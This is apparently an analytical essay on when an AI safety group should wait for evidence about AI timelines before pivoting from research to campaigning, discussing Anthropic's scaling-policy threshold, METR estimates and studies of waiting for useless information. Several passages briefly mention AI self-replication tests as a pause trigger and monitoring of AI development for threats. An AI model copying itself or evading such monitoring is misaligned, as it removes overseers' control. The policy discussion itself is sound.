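Tewari adds that a pilot is worth little if its lessons no longer apply when the model changes, however good the demonstration looks. Similarly, a campaigner who knows the relevant officials would be useful in many possible campaigns, whereas a detailed plan to support one bill is worthless if the bill fails in committee.

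### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments prepare by building the ability to regulate AI well later, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. Their case depends on four assumptions: AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years; nobody knows what form that change will take; such a technology will need some government oversight; and the institutions to provide it will take years to build. They argue that a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late.

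This argument is mainly about lead time. Suppose a government faced the example group's 12-month window and six-month wait for evidence. If it needed two years to hire experts, pass laws and set up secure channels for information, q would be 0.09. If it had already done all that and needed only four months to act, q would be 0.48.

Winter and Bullock suggest requiring AI companies to report on their models to a government office, protecting whistleblowers, funding more model testing, and creating a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. They expect this to burden companies very little. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the US government proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

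They are much less concerned about the burden on governments, which they think should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that when so much is at stake, a measure is justified even if it has a 95% chance of being wasted. That reasoning would support nearly any measure that might help, including several that compete for the same legislators' attention. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the broader claim that preparing too much does less harm than preparing too little, which they say can justify almost any precautionary spending if taken to extremes. Even a government with plenty of money may have limited political capital, and a small group has little of either.

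Preparation can also change the decision it is meant to serve. Winter and Bullock say that the powers they recommend don't lend themselves to abuse. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all their recommendations but questions this claim, because a sufficiently motivated government can make a power far more forceful than its drafters imagined. The example group faces a milder version of this problem, because any campaigners it hires to be ready will have a personal interest in arguing for the campaign.

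Preparation also goes out of date. Winter and Bullock describe SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies, which can act faster than legislatures, to define which models a law covers and to update those definitions.

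The proposal is weakest where timelines are shortest. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the most aggressive forecasts are right, much of the institutional preparation they recommend may come too late. A government that begins a two-year programme today gains little from it if only one year remains to act.

### Pivoting first and going back

All these figures treat the pivot as permanent. Suppose instead that the group could return to its research. Under long timelines it would then score 8, less than the 10 for never having left, because it has lost time and some staff. Under short timelines it would score 5, because it has abandoned a useful campaign partway through. The group could pivot today and go back only if the signal is slow:

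- Long timelines: 30% of the time the result is fast, and the group continues the campaign and scores 5. Otherwise it returns and scores 8. The average is 7.1.
- Short timelines, evidence in time: 80% of the time the group continues and scores 8. Otherwise it returns by mistake and scores 5. The average is 7.4.
- Short timelines, evidence too late: the group is still campaigning and scores 8.

With q at 0.67, the average under short timelines is 7.6 and the whole plan is worth 7.35. That is well above the 6.58 for waiting and the 6.5 for a permanent pivot. Late evidence doesn't hurt this plan. At a q of 0.48 it is worth slightly more, 7.41, because under short timelines the evidence can only lead the group to switch back by mistake.

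Pivoting first can beat waiting even if the return goes poorly. If going back under long timelines scored only 6, pivoting first would be worth 6.65, still more than waiting. The two options are equal when going back scores about 5.8, so the group needs to recover only about a sixth of the 5 points that a mistaken pivot loses. A group that justifies waiting by saying it will soon know more should therefore explain why it couldn't pivot now and go back later.

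Climate economists have argued for decades about the common claim that governments should delay cutting emissions until scientists know more. *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (Webster 2000, published in *The Energy Journal* in 2002) tests this claim by comparing two cases. In one, governments choose a policy now and choose again ten years later, after all uncertainty about climate damage is gone. In the other, they make both choices without learning anything. If the best policy for the first ten years is the same in both cases, the prospect of learning is no reason to delay.

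Webster proved that the prospect of learning doesn't change the first choice if that choice has no effect on the marginal costs of the second, meaning the cost or damage from doing a little more or less later. For learning to matter, today's emissions have to change what is worth doing next, not just add to the total damage. Learning can then favor cutting emissions less now, if people mostly expect to regret having spent too much on cuts, or cutting them more, if people mostly expect to regret having cut too little.

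In a detailed model of the climate and the economy, Webster found that learning made almost no difference to the first decade's policy. In the basic model, it mattered only under a small fraction of possible assumptions, and those contradicted expert opinion. In one example, high climate sensitivity and slow absorption of carbon by the oceans were both 85% likely, and learning mattered only when the probability of severe damage was between 95% and 97.5%. Very little in the model linked one decade's choice to the next decade's costs. When Webster added such a link, by letting early cuts make later ones cheaper through new technology, learning mattered over a wide range of beliefs. It made the best current policy stricter when expected damage was moderate and looser when expected damage was high.

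For the example group, staying now makes a later pivot less valuable and perhaps useless, while pivoting now makes later research less valuable. If the group could learn nothing, pivoting would beat staying by 0.5 points. If it can learn but can't undo a pivot, staying and waiting is better by 0.08 points. If it can learn and can also go back, pivoting first is better by 0.77 points. The prospect of evidence therefore weakens the case for pivoting now if the pivot can't be undone, but strengthens it if it can.

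Webster concluded that people who argue over whether to act on climate change now or wait are really disagreeing about how bad it will be and how much it will cost to prevent, not about whether they will learn more. The same may be true of staff at an AI safety group who argue about whether to wait for the next evaluation.

### If the numbers are invented

The director made up every one of these inputs, so the difference between 6.58 and 6.50 means nothing. Refusing to write down numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because a group that waits is still acting as if q were high enough. It is better to vary each input until the verdict changes, and to report the values at which it changes instead of the totals. Webster calls such testing crucial, because experts' probabilities are subject to bias and the experts often disagree widely.

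The table does this for the irreversible pivot, changing one input at a time. The original verdict, with no lead time, is to wait. A four-month lead time changes it to pivoting now.

| Input | Value used | No lead time: pivot instead if | Four months: wait instead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of short timelines | 0.5 | above 0.51 | below 0.46 |
| Average time until the window closes | 12 months | below 10 months | above about 20 months |
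| Average time until the evidence arrives | 6 months | above 7.2 months | below 1.8 months |
| Chance of a fast result if timelines are short | 0.8 | below 0.75 | no possible value |
| Chance of a fast result if timelines are long | 0.3 | above 0.33 | below 0.18 |
| Late pivot, short timelines | 7 | below 6.7 | no plausible value |
| Pivot now, short timelines | 8 | above 8.2 | below 7.4 |
| Staying, long timelines | 10 | below 9.8 | above 10.8 |

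A change of a few percent in several of these inputs would reverse the verdict to wait, and nobody can estimate any of them that precisely. A director with no lead time should tell the board that the two options are about equal and that the choice can rest on other considerations.

The verdict to pivot is more robust. Catching short timelines more reliably wouldn't reverse it, since waiting would still be worse even if the signal never missed them. Fewer false alarms would reverse it only if the chance of a fast result under long timelines fell from 0.3 to below 0.18. Waiting would also win if a late pivot were worth about 8.5, which is more than a prompt one, or if the window were two-thirds longer than the director thinks. The verdict is most sensitive to the director's belief in short timelines. A fall from 0.5 to 0.46 would make waiting better, and below 0.44 the group should keep its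 current strategy. A director who wants to examine one input more closely should therefore choose that belief.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that would reverse the verdict. With a four-month lead time, a window of 15 months and a belief of 0.47 would reverse it together, though neither would alone. The group should also test a few sets of inputs that a thoughtful opponent would choose.

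When q is below 0.45, waiting is never the best choice, whatever probability someone assigns to short timelines. Anyone above the break-even belief should pivot now, and anyone below it should keep the current strategy and stop waiting. When q is 0.48, waiting is best only for someone who puts the probability of short timelines between 0.44 and 0.46. When q is 0.67, that range widens to between 0.36 and 0.51.

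The choice depends most on whether the group could return to its research after pivoting, which the table doesn't show. If it could return on the terms described above, it should pivot first at any probability of short timelines above about 0.34, with or without a lead time. The director should therefore find out whether the researchers would come back before putting much effort into refining q.

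### Splitting the effort

Being unsure about timelines is not in itself a reason for a group to put half its staff on each strategy. If half the staff achieve half as much, the split scores 5 under short timelines and 7.5 under long ones, an average of 6.25. That is midway between the averages for staying and pivoting, so splitting can't score higher than the better of the two.

Splitting the staff between the two strategies can win if the first people assigned to a strategy achieve more than the last. Suppose that, on either strategy, half the staff would achieve a share s of what the whole staff would. The split scores 10s under short timelines and 15s under long ones, an average of 12.5s, which beats pivoting now if s is above 0.52. If each strategy has a few outstanding projects and many ordinary ones, s might be 0.6, making the split worth 7.5. But s might be only 0.4, and the split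 worth 5, if a campaign needs a certain size before anybody in government notices it and a research team needs its full range of skills. A group whose size has changed can get some idea of s by comparing what it achieved at each size.

A split can also be the best choice because it keeps both strategies available. Suppose a full pivot would permanently break up the research team, but half the team could stay together and rebuild, and a half-sized campaign could expand with no lead time. The group splits now, then commits everything to one strategy when the evidence arrives. If every payoff is midway between those for waiting and those for a reversible pivot, this plan is worth 6.97, compared with 6.5 for the full pivot and 6.21 for waiting with a four-month lead time. But if the half-sized campaign achieved nothing until it expanded, the plan would be worth only about 6.

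Splitting usually makes more sense for the field as a whole than for one group, because the field can back both research and campaigning while each organization specializes and avoids the drawbacks of running two small teams. A group's best choice then depends on what others are already doing. If most comparable groups have stayed with slow research, the next campaign may be worth more than the 8 in the table under short timelines. In that case, the director should raise that score rather than divide the staff.

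Before settling for a split, the group could look for work that is useful on either timeline. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prioritize such investments, including technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, over policies that make sense only if a particular forecast is right. A strategy that scored 7 under both short and long timelines would beat waiting, pivoting for good and the 6.97 split, and the group could adopt it without more evidence about timelines.

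## Setting a trigger, a date and a default when waiting is right

The scores for waiting assume that the group will act on the result when it arrives. Suppose the example group spent the autumn of 2026 preparing its campaign, so it no longer needs lead time, and METR's next review of Anthropic is due in five months. Suppose also that most of the researchers would not come back after a pivot, so the group cannot pivot first and return later. As in the earlier case of a fixed date five months away, q is 0.66 and waiting is worth 6.57 points, compared with 6.50 for pivoting now.

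If the result is fast and the group finds a reason not to pivot, the outcome is the same as staying, which is worth 6 points on average. A 12% chance of ignoring a fast result would cancel the advantage of waiting. The leaders could easily find a reason in May, when the estimate will have a wide margin of error and another study will be on its way. So the group should set a trigger now, which is a result, written down in advance, that sets off a named change of strategy, in this case the pivot. It should also write down who will judge the result and when, and what happens if no result comes.

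### Choosing the threshold and the default

The position of the threshold can determine whether waiting is worthwhile. The director had planned to treat an estimate close to METR's last one, 1.9 times the earlier rate, as inconclusive, and gave that outcome a probability of one half. If only a clearly high estimate triggers the pivot, waiting is worth 6.41, which is less than pivoting now. Suppose the director instead sets a single threshold at 2.0, and thinks an estimate at or above it has a probability of 0.8 if timelines are short and 0.3 if they are long. The estimate is then as informative as the strong signal, and waiting is worth 6.57, more than pivoting now. The wide middle band lost information because it treated estimates of 1.7 and 2.1 as equivalent.

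The default is what the group does if nothing has arrived by the review date. The director leans towards pivoting today, so pivoting may seem the natural default, but the calculation gives the opposite answer. Under short timelines, a pivot in May gains 5 points if the window is still open and nothing if it has closed, an average of 3.3. Under long timelines it loses 5. In general:

Break-even belief at the review date = L / (q × G′ + L)

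where G′ is the gain from a late pivot that is still in time. Here the break-even belief is 5/8.3, or 0.60, and the director's is 0.5. The default is therefore to stay. The case for pivoting was worth half a point in December, and the delay has used it up. If waiting did less harm, the default could be the pivot. With a q of 0.9 and a late pivot worth the full 8 points, the break-even belief would be 0.48.

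A missing report may also be evidence. If AI were speeding up research dramatically, Anthropic might be more reluctant to let outsiders describe it. The director should pivot when no report arrives if that outcome is at least one and a half times as probable under short timelines as under long ones. Anyone who thinks the ratio is that high should write it down in advance, because in May it will look like an excuse. The director in the example thinks delays are mostly administrative and equally likely either way. Even then, the group should pivot now unless the chance of getting no report is below about 12%.

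### A record for the example group

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and decision-maker | 7 December 2026. The director, with the board's approval. |
| Choice for now | Stay with the alignment research. |
| Choice deferred | Move most staff and money into a campaign to slow frontier development. |
| Why not pivot first | Most of the senior researchers say they would not return. |
| Estimates | Probability of short timelines: 0.5. Chance that the window is still open in May if timelines are short: 0.66. Waiting: 6.57. Pivoting now: 6.50. |
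| Awaited result | METR's next estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. |
| Threshold | A central estimate of 2.0 or more. Other figures in the report don't count. |
| Judge | The board's treasurer, who works on neither programme. |
| Review date | 14 May 2027. |
| If 2.0 or more | The pivot starts on 17 May. The board has already approved it. |
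| If below 2.0 | The group stays, lets the campaign director go, and announces that it has chosen the research. |
| If there is no report, or no such figure | The same as below 2.0. A late report counts until the end of July. |
| Changes to this record | In writing, with the date and the reason, and only before Anthropic publishes its next risk report. |
| Loss accepted | A 17% chance that timelines are short and the window closes before the result arrives. |

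The limit for a late report comes from the earlier finding that even a fast result doesn't justify a pivot once q falls below 0.375. With a 12-month average window, q falls below that level after almost 12 months. But a group that has let its campaign director go needs four months to pivot again, so its limit moves forward to the end of July.

The treasurer is the judge because the researchers' and campaign director's jobs depend on the answer. The treasurer only has to find one number in one document, and needs no opinion about timelines. The last row lets the board object in December to the risk it is taking.

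### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. It includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic will treat as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, progress accelerates dramatically, and three things have to be true:

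- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
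- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind the models by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic points out that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

Within four months, people had given several answers to whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. METR, which calls it an early warning threshold, found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. On 2 November, in an amended filing for its public offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment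 that Anthropic had already crossed it. The assessment covered the period up to October, so her conclusion is compatible with the researchers' view of the July models.

On 9 November, Anthropic published a document saying that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the filing again to say that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

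Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to much less than a pause. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to become better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its own safeguards, and to publish risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but says it can't commit to adopting them on its own.

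The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. In other situations, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

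Some of these duties depend on how Anthropic met the threshold. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's determination is based on models that don't exist yet, so it isn't clear that the duty applies to any current model.

In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and promised further reports. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The policy's list of measures for the threshold doesn't include a release pause, so an outsider could not have predicted this step from the trigger. When Anthropic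 (2026) updated its policy page two days after the pause, it still listed the July version as current.

### Why the threshold was hard to judge

The threshold of 2 lay well inside METR's plausible range for October, and METR's July figure was 1.97, which no available measurement can distinguish from 2. A group can't avoid this problem by choosing a different threshold, because it would learn nothing from one far outside the plausible range. It can avoid arguing about margins of error by agreeing in advance to use the central estimate, as in the example record.

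Anthropic's trigger also depends on judgments that no benchmark can settle. Somebody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, decide whether automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and predict whether the trend will continue. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Because all three conditions must be met, somebody who wants to keep waiting can justify it by doubting any one of them.

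The words "or expect" let a company act before an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, which describe research that is already finished. A company that waits for the scores will act late, and in the November filing Anthropic acknowledged that it had failed in the past to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. The filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and the forecasts METR saw are redacted.

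Anthropic also judges for itself whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that competitors pose anyway. A small group could get a more independent judgment by asking a board member at another organization.

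### A trigger based on an incident

Jurkovic's advice to lobby the federal government if a much worse incident happens is also a conditional plan. The table compares how clearly he and Anthropic specify each element.

| Element | Anthropic's threshold | Jurkovic's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Awaited result | Faster AI progress, carefully defined | A major incident of unspecified kind |
| Threshold | Double the earlier rate, plus judgments about the cause and the future | About ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack, with no measure of severity |
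| Judge | Anthropic | Nobody named |
| Date | None | Within six months of November 2026 |
| Action | A list of safety measures, with delays only in certain competitive situations | Lobby Congress or the Trump administration for a pause or an aggressive slowdown |
| If nothing happens | Carry on, with a risk report every three to six months | Press AI companies and California instead |

Jurkovic describes the event much less clearly than the date, the action and the default. An attack could affect ten times as many computers while doing less damage, and people could disagree about whether it counted. An organization adopting his plan should choose a measure, such as the number of organizations breached or the money lost, and find the figure for the Hugging Face attack before the next incident. It should also choose who will decide, within days of an incident, whether it counts, because a lobbying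 campaign that starts after two months of argument may miss the period when legislators are paying attention.

The example group's trigger, METR's estimate, would change the director's belief about timelines. Jurkovic's trigger, a severe incident, might do that too, but he mainly expects it to make federal action achievable, which would make lobbying in Washington more worthwhile. So someone already certain of short timelines would still have a reason to wait for the incident before lobbying there. They would have no reason to wait before starting on the companies and California, and Jurkovic doesn't suggest that they should.

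### When a trigger goes out of date

In AI safety, one conditional plan of this kind is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if its AI shows a certain dangerous capability. When people in the field debated a pause in 2023, some preferred one that would begin only when standard tests showed that a system was too risky. One suggested trigger was an AI agent passing ten tasks from a set designed to test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Supporters argued that researchers would have more capable models to study by then, and that more people would agree to a pause that required nothing of them yet. One critic replied that international agreements take years to negotiate, longer than the warning such a trigger would give, so governments had to start before the condition was met.

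Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and its later changes support the main objection to fixed triggers, that they become obsolete. In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as a trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought the level it had chosen called for them. It also gave up tests specified in advance, saying they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a threshold and the company couldn't be certain of its safety. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

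*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, says that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means that outsiders who relied on the old trigger overestimated how binding it was.

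In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count.

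The example group can allow revisions without losing the benefit of a trigger if it dates and explains each revision before anyone involved could know the result. Anthropic already documents its revisions well, publishing every version of the policy with the changes marked and explaining them in a changelog. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a good model for a small organization's records. In February 2026, the company recorded a target date of 1 January 2027 for its goal of finding flaws in its own safeguards, along with the comparison it would use to judge success and its "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It later added that it had completed the goal on 6 October.

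Timing is harder for a company that holds the evidence itself. Anthropic last revised its acceleration threshold on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its August risk report. Under the revision, constant or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if it is still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. The change probably made little difference in July, since progress was speeding up, but Anthropic was setting the threshold while it had access to data on whether it had met it. The example group doesn't have that problem with METR's estimate, but Anthropic's next risk report could reveal the answer, so the record forbids changes after that report appears.

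If METR replaces the index or stops publishing the figure, the group follows the default and doesn't need to invent a new trigger in May. It can then choose a new trigger for a later decision, but can't use it to reopen this decision.

The other part of the objection is that people will set triggers that never go off. The group can check for this by writing down how likely the trigger is to go off. In the example, an estimate of 2.0 or more has a probability of 0.55. Suppose the director had instead set the threshold at 4.0, and believed an estimate that high had a probability of 0.05 if timelines are short and 0.01 if they are long. Waiting would then be worth 6.06 points, barely more than the 6 for never pivoting and well below the 6.50 for pivoting now.

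A threshold that looks distant may also turn out to be close. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's threshold of 2 would have seemed years away to someone with that forecast.

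## Recognizing an empty appeal to option value

A group can sincerely believe that it is waiting for evidence even if it has never written down what evidence would trigger a change of strategy. In experiments, people often wait, and even pay, for information that would not change their choice.

### Paying to learn an exam result

The best-known experiment is in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Shafir (1992). They asked 66 students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, one day before the exam result came out. For a non-refundable $5, they could keep the offer open until they knew the result. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) report in *Reason-based choice* that 61% paid the $5, 32% bought the holiday and 7% turned it down.

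Two other groups of 67 students faced the same offer but already knew their result. Of those told they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, as did 57% of those told they had failed. Tversky and Shafir argue that most students had a good reason to go either way, as a reward for passing or a consolation for failing, but those who didn't know their result had no definite reason to buy the holiday. An AI safety group could get stuck in the same way if it would pivot under short timelines because the work is urgent, and under long ones because the work needs years to build up.

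A further 123 students said what they would do after each result, and two-thirds made the same choice both times. So the result could have mattered to only about a third of students, yet 61% paid to see it. This is strong evidence but not proof, because about 30% paid the $5 even when they already knew the result. If none of those people belonged to the third whose choice depended on the exam, the two groups would add up to 63%, enough to account for everyone who paid. But in that case, about half of the people who paid did so just to put off the decision.

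In *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) show that such comparisons between separate groups can prove little. If 54% would buy after a pass and 57% after a fail, we can only be certain that at least 11% would buy after both (54 + 57 − 100). More than that, 32%, bought without knowing the result, so the purchases alone don't show that anyone was inconsistent.

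In another of Tversky and Shafir's experiments, the same 98 students answered every version of a question about repeating a bet. Most would bet again if they knew they had won the first time, and most would if they knew they had lost, but only 36% would if they didn't know the result. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens count 30 students whose answers were inconsistent, which is much stronger evidence. This experiment has been harder to repeat, however. In 2021, Ziano and colleagues ran both experiments again with 890 people online. The effect in the holiday experiment was slightly larger than the original, at 0.30 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the betting experiment it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos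 also note in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (2020) that other researchers had difficulty replicating the betting result.

Tversky and Shafir also found that the effect disappears when people first realize what they would choose after each result. An AI safety group can get the same benefit by listing the possible results and its choice after each one.

### How waiting gives weight to useless news

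Irrelevant news can change people's decisions once they have waited for it, which makes waiting more than a small mistake. Bastardi and Shafir (1998) found this in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*. They told 140 students that an interesting course would have a less popular professor than usual, and 82% still registered. They told another 149 students that the professor would be announced the next day, and 56% waited. Almost half of those who waited declined the course after learning that it would have the less popular professor. In total, 29% of the second group declined, compared with 18% of the first. Both groups ended up with the same facts, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the holiday study.

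The effect can also make people more favourable. When Bastardi and Shafir asked students to act as loan officers, 71% rejected an applicant with an unpaid debt of $5,000. When students could wait to find out whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000, three-quarters waited. They learned that it was the lower figure, and in total only 44% of students rejected the applicant. When the other possible figure was $1,000, so that $5,000 came as bad news, most of those who waited rejected the applicant. Students who waited without being given any possible figures made about the same decisions as those who knew the debt from the start.

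Most of these choices were hypothetical, but two experiments used real stakes. In one, 45 students could enter a raffle for a tape player, and the winner would have to pay $30 for it. Of those who knew the price at once, 57% entered, but only 23% of those who first heard that it might be $10 or $30 did. In the other, students could accept $2 out of $10 from another player or leave both with nothing. The share who refused rose from 20% to 35% when they could wait for the offer. Professionals may behave similarly. Princeton University reports that Shafir asked dialysis nurses whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. Among those who first chose to have a compatibility test, 65% were willing, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start that they were compatible.

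Bastardi and Shafir describe such mistakes as self-erasing, because people who have waited for useless information then base their decision on it, which makes the wait seem justified. Suppose the example group would pivot today if it knew that METR's next estimate would be 1.7. It waits instead, thinks of the result as "above 2 or below 2", gets 1.7 and stays. Both the group and an outsider would think the estimate had changed the decision.

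Setting a threshold doesn't prevent this by itself, and might even cause it, because the effect was strongest when people had two contrasting results in mind. The group has to derive the threshold from its payoffs and its break-even belief before it starts waiting.

### Hesitation and the price of delay

*Weighing waiting* (Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations for such delays. One is that people want the missing fact. The other, which Tykocinski and Ruffle proposed in 2003, is that people lack confidence in their choice. Duncan and colleagues expected to find both at work, but their results mostly went against the first. They gave 160 students versions of the course problem. With six seats left, 48% of those who didn't know who would teach waited, compared with 32% of those who already knew it would be the less popular professor, a difference too small to be statistically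 reliable.

With only one seat left, nobody waited to learn who the professor would be. Yet 21% of the students who already knew still put off the decision. A second experiment, in which students had to pay to hold a CD player for a day, showed a similar pattern.

The students stopped waiting for useless news once they could see what they might lose by waiting. An AI safety group rarely gets such a clear warning, because nobody announces when a decision window will close. Writing down the chance of missing the window, as the example record does with its 17%, gives the board a similar warning. It may help less when leaders don't feel ready to choose.

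Having more good options can make people hesitate more. Shafir and colleagues describe a study in which 34% of students put off buying a CD player when a shop offered one bargain, and 46% did when it offered two. When the second player was clearly inferior, only 24% waited. An organization with two promising new strategies may therefore keep its old one longer than if it had a single alternative, even though both look better than the old one.

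### Evidence as a sign of competence

Organizations also ask for evidence because other people are watching. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March argued that organizations gather far more information than they use, and then ask for more. This is partly because the people who request a study often don't pay for it, and because critics blame a manager more readily for missing a warning than for commissioning an unnecessary report. Organizations also collect information to monitor their surroundings, without any particular decision in mind.

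But Feldman and March also thought that information has symbolic value. In a culture that admires rational choice, asking for evidence makes a manager look careful and competent, whether or not the evidence affects anything. They based this on earlier studies of how organizations behave, and didn't measure how much information was gathered for show. Bastardi and Shafir expected people to wait more when deciding somebody else's fate, because having more information makes them look and feel more responsible. About three-quarters waited in their admissions and loan problems, compared with 56% in the course problem, though the problems differed in other ways too.

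The director of an AI safety group sounds more responsible to funders when saying "we are waiting for METR's next assessment" than when saying "we aren't sure and don't want to decide", and may not know which of the two is true.

### Options that nobody lets expire

In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal criticized the way companies justify speculative projects as options. Companies usually argue that a small investment now gives them the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. That right is valuable only if the company gives up when the news is bad. A stock option has an expiry date and depends on a price its owner can't influence, but a project often has no expiry date, and its managers can always try to rescue it by changing the technology or looking for different customers. However poor the results, nobody can prove that another year's work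 would fail, so the company keeps paying and never uses the flexibility that was supposed to justify the first investment.

A company can avoid this by committing in advance to its goals and stopping conditions. Adner and Levinthal pointed out that the company then loses some of the benefit of exploring, since a project that fails at its original purpose may prove useful for another.

The *Academy of Management Review* published replies in the same issue. Rita McGrath, Walter Ferrier and Aubrey Mendelow defended a broader use of option reasoning and treated the difficulty of stopping as something companies could manage. Bruce Kogut and Nalin Kulatilaka stressed the discipline of market prices, which keep managers from giving an option whatever value suits them. Adner and Levinthal answered that the tradeoff between discipline and flexibility remains. Kogut and Kulatilaka's reply is of little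 help to an AI safety group, whose research has no market price.

Their argument suggests that a group should prefer evidence it can't influence. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic meets this condition for the example group. If the group had instead promised to pivot "if our alignment research isn't working", its researchers could respond to every disappointing year by trying a new research direction and putting off the pivot.

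The same problem affects a group that pivots first and plans to go back. With no lead time, that plan was worth 7.35 points, assuming the group always returns to its research after a slow result. If it would return only half the time, because the campaigners keep finding reasons to continue, the plan is worth 6.93. The plan would still beat waiting, which is worth 6.58, even if the group returned only about one time in ten. But if the group would never return, the pivot is permanent and worth 6.50.

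### Five signs and their innocent explanations

An outsider can't observe a group's motives, but can check what it has said and done.

| Sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No named result | Whether the group can say which finding, from whom, would change its strategy | The evidence is confidential, or naming it would encourage an AI company to withhold it |
| No date | Whether the group has set a day to decide even if nothing arrives | The producer publishes irregularly, and the group reviews its strategy every quarter anyway |
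| The same plan after every result | What the group would do after a high, low or inconclusive result, and whether its hiring and grants already assume the answer | The result matters to a different decision, or to a board or funder who has yet to agree |
| A threshold raised after it was met | Dated versions of the threshold, compared with the date of the result | The measure turned out to be faulty, for example because models had learned to pass the test without the skill |
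| Evidence demanded for moving but not for staying | What would persuade the group that its present strategy is right, and when it last looked | A mistaken pivot would do much more harm than a mistaken decision to stay |

The third sign is the most serious, because evidence that can't change the choice has no value for the decision, however good it is. It is also the easiest to check from records. A group that accepts a three-year research grant during a five-month wait has probably already made its decision, unless the funder has agreed that the group can spend the money on a different strategy.

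For the fourth, the timing of the change matters more than its direction. A group that raises its threshold two months before the result, because the test has become too easy, has done nothing suspicious. If it discovers the same flaw the day after the result, it should say what it would have done had the test gone the other way.

Checking for the last sign requires a number. If a director wants to be 90% sure before changing strategy, the outsider can ask what estimate of gains and losses that figure is based on, and how sure the group was when it chose its current strategy.

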